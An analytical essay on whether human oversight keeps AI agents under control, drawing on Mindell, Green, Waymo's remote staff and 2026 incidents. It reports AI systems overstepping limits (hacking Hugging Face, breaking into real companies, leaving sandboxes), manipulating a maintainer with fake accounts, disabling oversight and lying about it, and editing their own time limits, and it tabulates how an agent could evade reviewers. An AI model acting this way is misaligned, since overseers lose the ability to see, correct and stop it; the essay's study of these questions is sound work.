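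Microsoft published a draft code of conduct for its AI models on September 14, 2026. *Microsoft sets out humanist AI code* (Gibson, 2026) reports that it covers the company's in-house MAI models. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft AI, called it a constitution of sorts for future models in an interview with Reuters (*Microsoft Drafts Code Of Conduct To Keep Its AI Under Human Control*, 2026). *Microsoft's new code of conduct promises more control over AI development* (Woollacott, 2026) gives its overriding objective as meaningful human control over AI. Among other things, models must not try to evade human oversight or carry out offensive cyber operations. Microsoft was not yet training models on the draft. It planned to consult the public, publish a revised version toward the end of 2026 and use that version from 2027.

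The draft governs how models behave, and it could fully succeed even if no one watched them. The agent that worked while its user slept might have complied with all of it. Mindell wants systems that people can understand and adjust, whereas Microsoft wants models that don't resist adjustment.

A limit that a person sets is useful only if the agent leaves it alone. Passi and Singh describe a test of the AI Scientist, a system for automating research that Sakana AI introduced in 2024. When its experiments ran past a time limit, it tried to edit the code to extend the limit instead of making the experiments faster. Microsoft's draft code of conduct would have models fail a task rather than work around the rules, according to THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (September 2026).

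### Green's objection to oversight rules

Rules that require human oversight could do harm by making faulty systems look safe enough to use. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) examines 41 laws, guidelines and other policy documents from around the world, and argues that they have this effect because people mostly can't do what the policies expect. Green uses "human oversight" to mean a person's judgment at the moment an algorithm produces a particular decision, such as a judge considering a risk score.

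Some of the policies restrict only decisions that are "solely" automated, so an agency can avoid the restriction by having someone rubber-stamp the result. Others require "meaningful" oversight but don't define it. Some guidance treats a reviewer who agrees with the algorithm too often as evidence that the decision is really automated. Green replies that people tend to override algorithms in the wrong cases. For example, judges in several parts of the United States often detained defendants whom the algorithm had recommended releasing. Similarly, if a company required its reviewers to reject 10% of an agent's actions, they could meet the quota by rejecting harmless ones.

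A Wisconsin case shows how requiring human judgment can hide a problem. The state's Supreme Court allowed judges to consult COMPAS, software that estimates whether a defendant will be arrested again, as long as the score did not determine the sentence. It upheld the defendant's sentence because the lower court would have imposed the same one without the score. Green points out that there is no reason to use a score that never changes a sentence, and that if scores do change sentences, the court's worries about errors and bias remain.

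Oversight rules can also shift blame to the human overseer. After police in Detroit arrested a man because of a false facial-recognition match, all three companies behind the system blamed the officers. The police chief blamed the investigation rather than the facial recognition, although he had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. The officers had been careless, but the chief and the companies had chosen to give them an unreliable system. Having officers oversee it gave the chief and the companies someone else to blame.

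False reassurance from human review could let more dangerous actions through. If a regulator permits twice as many agents because a person will review each one, and the reviewers catch 14% of dangerous actions, roughly the rate in Anthropic's experiment, the number that get through rises by 72%, since twice 86% is 172%. The reviewers would have to catch half of the dangerous actions to keep that number from rising.

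The claim that oversight rules lead regulators to permit more systems is harder to establish. Green supports it mainly with cases like these, which don't show how many systems agencies would have rejected without the promise of human review. Most of the underlying studies also concern software that gives a judge or an official one recommendation at a time. Some of their results are encouraging, such as an evaluation in which child-welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overrode many of an algorithm's errors. Agents are harder to oversee because they take many more actions, though it helps that a programmer can test their code.

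Green still wants governments to oversee their algorithms. Before adopting one for important decisions, an agency should have to justify it in writing and present evidence that the proposed form of oversight works. The public would then review the justification, and the agency could go ahead only with approval. This would put the burden of proof on whoever wants to use the system. Applied to AI agents, the rule would require a company to show a regulator how often the person who approves payments catches a bad one, not just state that a person approves every payment.

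### Designing oversight that people can do

A company that had to produce such evidence would have a reason to make its reviewers better. Mitchell and colleagues, and Passi and Singh, suggest ways to do this that are more specific than Mindell's perfect five.

Both recommend deliberate friction, which means slowing the work at certain points so that a person has to think. An employee might write down what a corrected invoice should look like before seeing the agent's version, which makes a plausible wrong answer less likely to sway them. At an important step, the software might prompt the employee to state the assumption behind the approval.

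Friction has to be selective or it will cancel the benefit of using an agent. If an employee spent a minute on each of 10,000 actions, the review would take 167 hours. In Anthropic's sample of tool calls, only 0.8% appeared to be irreversible. At that rate, the employee would review only 80 of the 10,000 actions, which would take an hour and 20 minutes. The saving depends on software correctly recognizing which actions are irreversible, since any it missed would go ahead without review.

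What the reviewer sees also matters. Passi and Singh recommend showing people a few cues that reveal a failure in time to act, instead of everything the agent does. In the biology laboratory they studied, a researcher they call Ryo was testing whether agents could tell when a fly's leg was on the ground and when it was swinging through the air. He began by plotting the positions of the left and right legs. The legs of a walking fly alternate, so he could see at a glance that something had already gone wrong if the two lines didn't rise and fall in opposition.

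Ryo also knew of an error that might not show up in his plot. Python counts from zero and MATLAB counts from one, so an agent that moves data between them can shift every label by one frame of video. The code still runs without errors, and the plot still looks reasonable. Choosing a cue that makes particular failures easy to spot requires knowing the work well.

Mitchell and colleagues therefore want reviewers to practice the underlying task regularly without AI, which addresses Bainbridge's worry that skills fade. To limit fatigue, they suggest enforced breaks, rotation between tasks, and shifts that divide long or risky jobs among several people. Companies could also plant known errors in an agent's work and see whether reviewers notice. A reviewer who misses them might get a break, a different task or more training. Mitchell and colleagues warn that this is a form of workplace surveillance,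 and that managers could use the results to judge employees' performance.

Skilled and alert reviewers still need the power to act. Passi and Singh say that companies should specify who can halt an agent, revoke its passwords, order it to repeat its work or challenge a result before anyone relies on it. Those people need time, training and staff, and the company should count oversight as part of their job instead of adding it to a full workload. Mitchell and colleagues add that the reviewer shouldn't be someone who benefits from approving the work, and that companies should drop productivity targets that discourage careful review. The firm that set out to double its merged pull requests adopted roughly that kind of target.

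These proposals answer a good part of Green's objection by making it more likely that an overseer can do the job and by returning some responsibility to the companies that build and use agents. But they don't help when a system's purpose is the problem. Green argues that even perfect oversight would not justify using an accurate system for unjust surveillance, and might make the system harder to oppose.

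### Whether the remedies work

Neither Mitchell and colleagues nor Passi and Singh report a trial of their remedies. Mitchell and colleagues assembled theirs from earlier research and added a few new ideas, while Passi and Singh drew on their fieldwork. The evidence for individual remedies is mixed and comes mostly from experiments with software that advises people.

Some evidence supports adding friction. Green cites experiments in which people and algorithms did better together when the person had to make a preliminary decision before seeing the algorithm's suggestion. But Mitchell and colleagues note early evidence that users dislike systems that reduce their overreliance. A company selling agents might therefore hesitate to add friction, even if it makes customers more careful.

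Green reports that training can reduce some aspects of automation bias but can't eliminate it, and that the bias persists even when people are explicitly told to verify the system's output. Article 14's requirement that overseers stay alert to the bias may therefore do little to prevent it.

Explanations have done worse. In some of the studies Green reviews, they didn't help people use an algorithm's predictions better. In others, they made people trust wrong recommendations more, and in one experiment people trusted the algorithm more even though the explanations had no basis in how it worked. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' clearer interface had a similar drawback.

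Indirect evidence supports planting errors. The programmers Dissanayake and colleagues studied seemed to check more carefully just after a visible failure, but not for long. If that pattern is real, planted errors could keep reviewers alert, but companies would have to plant them often and quickly tell reviewers which ones they had missed.

A company could test the whole set of remedies by repeating Anthropic's experiment with two groups of reviewers, one working as usual and the other with breaks, preliminary decisions and the authority to stop the agent. If the remedies raised the catch rate from 14% to 28%, about 130 people in each group would be enough to detect the improvement four times out of five. The reviewers with the remedies would still miss 72% of the dangerous commands, far more than Anthropic's automated check did.

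## How far software agents resemble vehicles

Nearly all of Mindell's examples are vehicles, so his conclusion applies to AI agents only if they resemble vehicles in the relevant ways. The table below compares the two. A feature strengthens the case for applying his conclusion to agents if it gives companies a reason to keep people involved or helps those people control the agents. A feature that does the opposite weakens the case.

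| Feature | Vehicles | AI agents | Effect on the transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed of action | Fast, and a moving vehicle can't wait for an answer | Fast, but usually able to wait | Weakens it slightly |
| Systems per overseer | Two pilots per airliner; about 40 driverless taxis per remote worker | As many as a company chooses | Weakens it |
| Cost of copying | A new machine each time | The price of the computing | Weakens it |
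| Range of tasks | One job, in conditions that engineers can describe | Almost anything a person can do on a computer | Mixed |
| Physical limits | In one place, short of fuel, visible to strangers | Few | Weakens it |
| Safe stopped state | A car can pull over, but an aircraft must land | Usually just a pause | Strengthens it |
| Trained operators | Licensed and tested | Anyone with an account | Weakens it |
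| Certification | Permits, test miles and recalls | Little that is comparable | Weakens it |
| Savings from removing the person | Small for submersibles, large for taxis | Large | Weakens it |
| Logs | Good, but the world outside the sensors goes unrecorded | Potentially every action | Strengthens it |
| Test environments | Simulators and closed tracks | Near-exact copies of the real system | Strengthens it |
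| Reversible actions | Nobody can undo a crash | Most actions | Mixed |

The number of systems per overseer and the savings from removing the person do most of the damage to the transfer.

### One person and 20 agents

Suppose one employee oversees 20 agents, and each takes three actions a minute. The employee then has 60 actions to judge every minute, or one second for each. Three actions a minute is not especially fast, since an agent can search a database or edit a file in a few seconds.

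Now suppose the company adds a filter, a program that lets 99% of the actions proceed and refers the other 1% to the employee, who needs a minute to judge each. The employee then gets 0.6 actions a minute, which take 36 seconds to judge, so the job becomes feasible. If the referrals arrive at random, an agent waits about 45 seconds on average before the employee starts judging its action.

There isn't much room for growth. One person can't keep up with 34 agents, or with 20 if the filter refers 1.7% of actions. If the billing system goes down and all 20 agents ask for help at once, the last one waits about 20 minutes.

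Safety now depends on how many dangerous actions the filter catches. The 20 agents take 28,800 actions in an eight-hour day. If one in 1,000 is dangerous, that is about 29 a day. A filter as good as Anthropic's automated check, which caught 89% of the dangerous commands in Anthropic's experiment, would refer about 26 of them to the employee. The employee would not see the other three, and so could not stop them.

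The employee mainly helps productivity. The filter refers 288 actions a day to the employee, of which 26 are dangerous and 262 are harmless. The company could stop all 26 by blocking everything the filter flags. The employee can't stop more than that, and stops fewer whenever they approve a dangerous action. The employee is useful for releasing the 262 harmless actions so that the agents can get on with their work.

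The filter does make the employee's task easier, because people notice common dangers much better than rare ones. About one in 11 referred actions is dangerous, compared with one in 1,000 of all actions.

Speed by itself is a smaller obstacle than the one-second figure suggests. Waymo's *Advice, not control* describes the staff who help its driverless taxis remotely. A signal typically takes about a quarter of a second to travel one way between a car and the staff overseas. At 65 miles an hour, the car moves 24 feet in that time, before anyone has begun to consider a response. By contrast, an agent about to send a payment can wait an hour for an answer, usually with no harm beyond the delay. People can't approve every action an agent takes, but they can approve selected ones more easily than they could approve a car's decision to brake.

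Agents also have a good connection to the people who use them. MIT News reported Mindell's point that better communications had made fully automated submersibles less useful, because people could contribute over even a weak link. A better link won't bring people back into an agent's work in the same way, because people have limited time to read what the agent sends.

### What vehicles have and agents lack

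Adding vehicles takes time and money. Stumpf's *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027* describes a reported plan to expand the fleet to that size from about 4,000 cars in October 2026. Waymo would have to obtain and equip about 16,000 more cars, which gives regulators months to object. By contrast, a company can start 16,000 software agents in an afternoon if it can pay for the computing.

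Copies of the same software also share its faults. Mindell told IEEE Spectrum that people drive so much that even a minute flaw in a car's software could kill thousands of people. Waymo's recalls for two faults in November 2026 covered all 4,488 of its cars (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). Thousands of agents built on one model would probably make many of the same mistakes too. A developer can send a correction to every copy at once, but has to find the mistake first.

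Strangers can help find a vehicle's mistakes because they can see it, but they wouldn't see a software agent altering a customer database. In the autumn of 2026, a driver filmed a Waymo car trying to pass highway patrol officers who were slowing traffic on a San Francisco freeway, and the video became popular. Paoletto (2026), in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*, reports that the incident was one of two behind the state's ban.

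Because a general-purpose agent does a wide range of tasks, it will meet more surprises than a submersible does, which is a reason to keep people involved. But its supervisor will also know less about each task. Gardhouse and colleagues write that when Claude ran Anthropic's office vending machine, it offered to deliver products in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. When reminded that it was a computer program, it tried to contact the company's security team. A supervisor hired for knowledge of snacks and prices would not have been looking for this kind of behavior.

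A narrow task also makes certification possible. In California, a company must test its cars first with a safety driver and then without one before it can apply to deploy them. The minimum for ordinary cars is 50,000 miles at each stage (Fredly, 2026, *California Approves Rules Allowing Automakers to Test, Deploy Heavy-Duty Autonomous Vehicles*). Under the same rules, adopted in April 2026, the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) can restrict how many cars a company runs and where, how fast and in what weather they drive. Remote staff must also meet licensing and training standards (California DMV, *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*).

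Agents have no obvious equivalent of a test mile. An agent might correct 50,000 invoices without error and still show little about how it would handle a legal dispute. Responsibility is also harder to assign. Gardhouse and colleagues point out that one company may develop the model, another may build it into a product and a third may deploy it, each knowing things the others don't. The person who types the goal may have had no training, whereas Waymo checks its remote staff's driving records and tests them for drugs.

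### Where agents are easier to control

An agent acts by sending requests to other software, so a company can record every request. Investigators of an air crash have to reconstruct some of what happened from wreckage and recordings, but a company with good logs can trace exactly which record an agent changed and when. But reading one day's log would take 40 hours if someone spent five seconds on each of the 28,800 actions in the example.

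Software companies can also test agents in very realistic conditions. An engineer can copy an entire billing program, run an agent on the copy a hundred times and discard the results. A car company can't copy a city to test its vehicles. The software tests are informative only if the agent behaves the same way in the copy as in the real system, and the copy doesn't include customers who argue with the agent.

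Most of an agent's actions are reversible, and this may be its most valuable advantage over vehicles. If the filter in the example referred only irreversible actions to the employee, and these made up 0.8% of all actions, as in Anthropic's sample, reviewing them would take 29 seconds of every minute. But a long series of steps that look harmless can set up a disastrous one.

An agent is also usually easy to pause. The rough equivalent for a driverless car is what engineers call a minimal risk condition, which usually means pulling over. This can fail when many cars stop at once. In Physics Today's *Q&A* (2026), Missy Cummings, a former Navy pilot who studies automation at George Mason University, describes a power outage in San Francisco in December 2025. She says Waymo's cars stopped and gridlocked the city because they were waiting for their remote operators. Paused agents don't block a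 street, but pausing one halfway through a set of bank transfers could leave the accounts in disorder.

These advantages make agents easier to control, but they also weaken one reason for keeping a person in the loop. If an employee can restore last night's copy of the billing program, nobody needs to approve each change to it. Mindell's crews couldn't restore a sunken submersible, so they had to prevent the accident. Reversibility therefore makes the approvals in Mindell's record less likely to reappear with agents.

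### Mindell's forecast about cars

Driverless cars are a fair test of the thesis in its own domain because they are vehicles, can kill people, and operate among pedestrians and other drivers, where Mindell expects autonomy to have problems.

In 2015 Mindell expected full autonomy only in niches such as Disney World. Google was then developing cars without human drivers, and MIT News reported that he did not expect this model to be the most successful, for both social and technical reasons. He said people were uncomfortable handing something as fundamental as driving to "a big, opaque corporation". When IEEE Spectrum asked about safety, he replied that nobody had demonstrated a fully autonomous car that was safer, and that there was no evidence that removing human judgment would help.

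Google's project became Waymo, which by November 2026 was operating in 15 American cities. *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) cites state figures showing that Waymo completed 1,528,823 driverless rides in California in September, or about 51,000 a day. By "niche", Mindell meant places with well-controlled conditions, which does not describe Los Angeles. Waymo's service could still be called a niche in another sense, because it accounts for a tiny share of American driving.

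The safety record is better than he expected too. Waymo reports that its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. Average human drivers covering the same distance in the same areas would have been in about 58 crashes that killed or seriously injured someone. Waymo's cars were in about three, or 95% fewer, regardless of who was at fault. Crashes with any injury were 82% less common.

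Waymo produced the comparison, but it used crash reports that federal law requires, and it publishes the data so that others can repeat the analysis. The estimates involve some judgment, since Waymo raises the human rate for all injury crashes because people don't report about a third of them to the police, but doesn't adjust the rate for serious ones. An error in these judgments couldn't plausibly explain a twentyfold difference. A more important limitation is that the human figures exclude freeways.

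Waymo has had some of its worst trouble on freeways. Three of its cars entered a construction closure on Highway 101, and the DMV barred the company from California's freeways from November 11, citing an "imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo said nobody was hurt. It then suspended freeway rides everywhere, for the second time in 2026. Recalls followed for cars that entered closed freeway lanes and cars that didn't stay stopped when police directed traffic by hand.

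Federal regulators are also examining whether an earlier Waymo software update worked. The company made the update because its cars had driven past school buses that had stopped with their red lights flashing. The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query* says that most of the reported incidents happened after November 17, 2025, when Waymo said the update was fully in place. There were no collisions. These failures resemble the ones Mindell warned about, because people on the spot are good at handling a police officer's gestures or a temporary closure.

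### What the remote staff do

In February 2026, Waymo had about 70 remote assistance workers on duty at any time for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or about one worker for every 43 cars. Not every car is on the road at once. The workers don't watch the cars continuously. When a car's software encounters a situation it can't resolve, it sends a question to a worker. The worker replies with advice, which the software may reject. Waymo says the workers do not steer or drive. Only a specialized team in the United States can move a car, and only after it has stopped, according to The Star's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026).

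Companies give their remote staff different powers. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report by Senator Edward J. Markey's office based on letters to seven companies, found that Tesla's staff can take over a car and drive it at up to 10 miles an hour. All seven companies refused to reveal how often their staff intervene.

California's figures give a partial answer for Waymo. Hubbard counts 161,824 stops for remote assistance there in the third quarter of 2026, about four for every 100 rides, or roughly one every 200 miles. Waymo's whole fleet was driving about four million miles a week in February. At California's rate, each worker on duty would handle fewer than two such stops an hour, though cars may also send questions without stopping.

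This is the arrangement in the 20-agent example, with the car's own software as the filter. It has the same weakness, because a worker who waits for requests can't correct a car that drives into a closed lane without requesting help. Remote workers can also make things worse. Markey's office cites a federal investigation which found that a Waymo car illegally passed a school bus after relying on incorrect information from a remote worker. The companies had assured the senator that their cars would ignore dangerous advice.

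### Why both sides can claim the result

Someone who agrees with Mindell can point out that autonomous vehicles still rely on people. MIT News summarized his evidence as showing that the most advanced vehicles still have a driver or pilot "somewhere in the network". Cummings says no car today is truly self-driving, because remote operators are "babysitting" all of them. When many of the cars needed help at once, traffic in San Francisco stopped.

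A critic can reply that none of these people drives. The worker in Arizona or the Philippines gives an opinion when a car requests one, and the car covers the next 200 miles by itself. On Sheridan and Verplank's scale, the driving is close to level 9, where the machine decides whether to inform a person. Mindell's perfect five allows a machine to work at level 9 for a while, but the user moves it up and down the scale. In a Waymo, the software makes that choice instead of the passenger.

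The two sides mostly agree about the facts but disagree about what counts as having a person in the system. If an adviser on call counts, Mindell was right, but then it is hard to imagine a car that would have proved him wrong. The historical regularity then becomes the wrapper claim, which is true of almost any machine.

Driverless cars therefore weaken the case for the regularity. Mindell inferred from it that cars would keep their drivers except in a few controlled places, but Waymo, the most successful driverless service, operates without them in the middle of large cities. Waymo doesn't contradict the wrapper claim, since its service still involves engineers, remote staff, cleaners and passengers.

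California's ban is better evidence for the regularity. Once the cars were operating close to other people's lives, officials limited their autonomy, as Mindell would have expected. But the DMV did this by restricting where the cars could go, not by putting a person in each car to approve lane changes.

What the result means for Mindell's recommendation is less clear. He said there was no evidence that removing human judgment was safe, and that is now out of date, at least for city streets. However, Waymo compares its cars with average drivers, some of whom are drunk, tired or looking at their phones. Mindell recommended a car driven jointly by an attentive person and good software, and Waymo's figures don't include such a car.

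Such a car may not do better. Cummings and her colleagues measured people's brain activity during four hours of simulated driving and found that it fell, on average, after about 20 minutes, even though the people were doing the driving. A driver with less to do would probably do no better. Cummings also recalls that in her three years flying the F-18, one of the first heavily computerized fighters, about one person a month died because of problems between pilots and their machines. She thinks the solution is to keep people involved and divide the work more carefully. But shared control also leads to accidents, and a fair test of the perfect five would have to count them.

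### The argument Mindell's critics made

In *Missing Engagement*, a blog post from December 2015, the economist Robin Hanson complained that he had looked through dozens of reviews of Mindell's *Our Robots, Ourselves* in the 75 days since its publication and found no thoughtful response from anyone who expected rapid automation. Hanson, himself skeptical of rapid automation, considered the charitable explanations that Mindell's opponents knew his arguments were solid or that they didn't think the past was any guide. He thought it more likely that intellectuals market their own views and ignore competing ones, much as companies advertise their products without mentioning a rival's.

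Readers supplied some of the missing replies in the comments. One wrote that removing the pilot from an airliner wouldn't save much of the cost of a flight, so airlines had little incentive to make pilotless flights acceptable to the public. Cars were different, the reader argued, because a driverless car can carry people who can't drive. Another expected driverless cars to make travel much cheaper, since a shared car could be on the road for ten hours a day or more. A third objected that the cars only had to be better than human drivers, not perfect, as Mindell seemed to require.

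The economic reply has held up well. A research submersible needs a ship and a crew whether or not anyone is steering it, so removing the pilot saves little. A taxi company, by contrast, has to pay a driver for every hour each car works. In most of Mindell's cases, keeping people cost little compared with losing the machine, and he extended the pattern to a case where keeping them was expensive.

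One reader offered Mindell odds of two to one, on up to $100, that before 2030 a company would be making more than 10,000 cars a year that could drive themselves within set conditions. Nobody has won yet. Waymo reportedly wants 8,000 cars by the end of 2026 and 20,000 by the end of 2027, so it would have to add 12,000 in 2027. If it does, and the cars count as mass production, the reader would have been right two years before the deadline.

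AI agents resemble taxis in this respect. Suppose the employee in the earlier example earns $60 an hour. If they spent ten seconds approving every action, they could keep up with only two agents, which would add $30 an hour to the cost of running each one. With the filter, they can cover 20 agents, which adds only $3 an hour to each. Replacing universal approval with the filter therefore saves the company $27 per agent-hour, and then removing the employee altogether saves only $3 more.

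Competition should therefore put much more pressure on companies to remove people who approve every action than people who answer occasional questions. Waymo removed its drivers and kept its remote staff, as we would expect from these costs. But companies would still have reason to economize on the remaining staff. If a better filter referred only one action in 1,000, the same employee could cover 200 agents for 30 cents an hour each. The employee would be just as busy but would know much less about what each agent was doing.

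## Whether a person in the loop prevents loss of control

An employee who oversees 200 agents can still refuse a bad payment when the filter sends it to them for review. Preventing loss of control would be harder, because the agents might be working around the employee. How much harder depends on what "loss of control" covers.

### What counts as loss of control

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published in February by a large group of experts, defines loss of control as AI systems operating outside anyone's control, where regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. By this standard, a company that takes a weekend to shut down a runaway agent has had a serious failure but hasn't lost control. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) adopts the same definition and adds that a permanent loss of control need not end in extinction, because people could live on indefinitely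 in a society they no longer run.

Apollo Research's *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) uses a graded scale instead. It compares 12 scenarios, drawn from 130 works, by how severe the harm is and how hard it would be to interrupt. A *deviation* causes some harm or inconvenience but less economic damage than the US government's threshold for a national-level event. *Bounded* loss of control causes great damage and is hard but possible to contain. *Strict* loss of control is permanent and as severe as an event can be, such as human extinction.

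Whether OpenAI's Hugging Face incident counts as loss of control depends on the definition. Booth (2026) reports in *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* that the agents took thousands of actions over a weekend in July, and that Hugging Face went to the police before it knew whose agents they were. The immediate consequences were limited. The table applies three definitions to the incident, including one that Stix and colleagues quote from a bill by US senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal.

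| Definition | What it requires | The Hugging Face incident |
|---|---|---|
| *International AI Safety Report 2026* | Nobody in control, and recovery extremely costly or impossible | Not loss of control, because OpenAI regained control |
| Apollo Research | Some degree of severity and persistence | A deviation, the lowest degree |
| Hawley and Blumenthal's bill | Any of several failures, such as operating beyond the intended scope | Loss of control |

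Booth writes that observers called the hack the first real case of loss of control. *The real danger in OpenAI's Hugging Face hack* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) quotes the cybersecurity professor Alan Woodward, who disagreed, saying that the agent had cheated to do what it was asked and had "not gone rogue". OpenAI also described the agent's actions as an unintended by-product of trying to solve the test. But none of the three definitions of loss of control requires an agent to rebel, and one that breaks into a company to improve its score may be just as hard to stop as one that is hostile to its developers.

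Other fields use "loss of control" differently. In aviation, it can mean that an aircraft has departed from its intended flight path, as Air France flight 447 did with pilots at the controls. In a Q&A on AI loss of control from the Institute for Security and Technology, a researcher described it as a "gradual erosion of human oversight that's already happening". That description may fit permission prompts, but it makes the term cover almost everything that worries people about agents.

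The *International AI Safety Report 2026* concentrates on *active* loss of control, in which AI systems undermine the people overseeing them. In *passive* loss of control, people hand over so many decisions that they can no longer control what happens, as in gradual disempowerment. The 2026 Singapore Consensus counts both as loss of control. Stix and colleagues left disempowerment out because it is so uncertain. Their scale therefore has no obvious place for a future in which everyone survives but has no say in what happens.

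### How likely experts think it is

Experts range from those who consider human extinction plausible to those who consider any catastrophic loss of control implausible. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the skeptics argue either that AI systems will never have the necessary abilities or that monitoring will catch dangerous behavior in time. The second argument depends on oversight working, so it can't also be a reason to trust oversight.

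The first argument has weakened since February, when the report stated that AI systems could not operate on their own long enough for a loss of control and could not reliably complete key steps in copying themselves to new computers. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), published by the AI evaluator METR, describes how OpenAI's agents coordinated a hack over several days in July. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) cites research that Anthropic published in October, *AI Models May Be Capable of Self-Replicating without Access to a Datacenter*.

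Stix and colleagues think society is highly unlikely to avoid the threat forever, though they don't estimate a probability. They expect companies to give more capable systems more access until a single malfunction could set off a bounded or strict loss of control. From then on, every change to the systems or their permissions brings another chance of such a malfunction. A 1% chance each year becomes a 63% chance over a century. However, this depends on the yearly chance staying roughly constant. If better safeguards halved it every year, the total would never exceed 2%.

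### Five conditions for stopping an agent

A person prevents loss of control only if five conditions hold: they can see what the agent is doing, they understand it, they can act in time, they have the authority and will to stop it, and the agent then stops. The first four largely overlap with Passi and Singh's conditions for effective oversight.

If each of the five conditions holds 90% of the time when the earlier ones do, the person succeeds only 59% of the time. Better training and more time could make the first four more likely to hold. But if the agent stops only half the time, even a perfect reviewer succeeds only half the time.

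| Condition | How a vehicle might break it | How an agent with conflicting aims might break it |
|---|---|---|
| The person sees the action | Ice blocks a sensor | It leaves the action out of its report |
| The person understands it | The vehicle turns southwest for no obvious reason | It gives a convincing but false reason |
| The person can act in time | The vehicle is moving fast | It finishes before anyone looks |
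| The person has the authority and will to stop it | A manager wants to stay on schedule | It persuades the person to let it continue |
| The system stops | A control jams | It carries on from another computer |

Mindell's cases all belong in the middle column. His vehicles malfunctioned, surprised their crews and sometimes killed people, but they had no aims of their own. Ice in an airspeed sensor doesn't get harder to detect when a pilot becomes suspicious. This is why a second instrument or pilot is usually such a good remedy, and why bringing people back in worked so often. His cases don't show whether people can take control back from a machine that acts to prevent it.

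Engineers' standard questions about control apply well to agents but have the same gap. They treat each failure separately, whereas a misaligned agent could cause several failures at once and for the same reason. The questions in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) cover wrong or late feedback to a controller, commands that never arrive, and systems that receive a command but don't respond as expected, for example because of disturbances or behavior that the engineers' model left out.

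The last condition can hold even if the agent would ignore an order to stop, because the company can end the agent's process or cancel its passwords. The condition fails if the agent has disabled the switch or is running somewhere the company can't reach, so it depends on what the agent can get access to as well as on how it tends to behave.

### What went wrong in 2026

In several incidents that came to light in 2026, people noticed the problem too late. According to Booth, Anthropic learned that one of its models had gained unauthorized access when the model emailed a researcher who was having lunch in a park. OpenAI's agents seem to have worked for a long time before the company noticed and intervened.

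Four more cases went unnoticed for longer. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes Claude models that broke into real companies' systems during tests of hacking skill. According to their prompts, the models were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration gave them access. Anthropic found three of the cases by having an AI agent search about 141,000 transcripts. The search missed the fourth, from January, which Anthropic came across in August while gathering transcripts for METR.

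Anthropic then scanned 481 million transcripts and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the first scan flagged. The review found the same four incidents and nothing else as bad. A person who spent one minute on each flagged transcript would have needed about 77 years of full-time work. At this scale, people can decide what to search for and read the worst results, but an AI system has to do most of the searching.

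A more troubling case for relying on human approval occurred at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body. The institute had asked Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs, the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organizations. In the worst case, described in UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026), the model submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer into accepting the code. The attempt did no real-world harm.

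The maintainer was a person in the loop, since the agent needed the maintainer to accept the code. The agent responded to this safeguard by trying to manipulate the maintainer. Experiments on permission prompts don't test this, because their agents only wait for an answer. A reviewer who is good at spotting dangerous commands may still give in when several apparent colleagues insist that a change is urgent.

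Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the test in simulation. Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were part of the simulation. It also frequently attacked in situations where it told the researchers, when they asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Models from other developers gave similar results, though the problem was most pronounced in Mythos 5. An overseer who reads such a model's reasoning would find an innocent explanation for the attack, which makes it harder to tell a confused agent from a dangerous one.

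The tests were unusual because AISI had deliberately left internet access on and the model's normal safeguards against hacking off, and had asked the model to hack. The rate of nine in 43 is therefore little evidence of how an agent that corrects invoices would behave. The incidents do show that capable agents sometimes push past limits to finish a task, but not that they want to escape.

They also contain some good news about the last condition. The day before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack, it said it had shut down another internal system after discovering that the system had left its *sandbox*, an environment meant to isolate it. The models that attacked Hugging Face moved part of their operation between online services to keep it going, but they presumably stayed on OpenAI's computers, where OpenAI could stop them. OpenAI would lose that advantage if an agent could copy itself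 elsewhere.

Older laboratory tests are less reassuring. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes models that disabled a simulated oversight mechanism after researchers told them to reach a goal "at all costs", then made false statements about what they had done. Another model copied files to new servers after researchers presented them as its own code and weights. These models had unusually strong instructions or an easy opportunity, so the tests show that such behavior is possible, but not that it is common.

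### Whether tests can show that an agent will stop

Developers have made progress on keeping models within limits. Anthropic tested several models in a deliberately weakened sandbox and counted how often they used passwords or files from outside it. Mythos 5 did so in 39% of scenarios. Its successor, Mythos 5.2, did so much less often, but still in 3.1% of them, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (November 2026). Anthropic rated the new model's risk of unsafe high-stakes behavior as low.

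Models also increasingly recognize tests. In the research behind UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), in 96% of cases an early version of Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment test. Anthropic's stricter measure counts only cases where evidence from inside the model linked this suspicion to a choice the model made. Mythos 5.2 met it in 43% of transcripts, compared with 32% to 36% for three other recent models. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) complains that the company offers little or no estimate of how recognizing tests changes the model's behavior.

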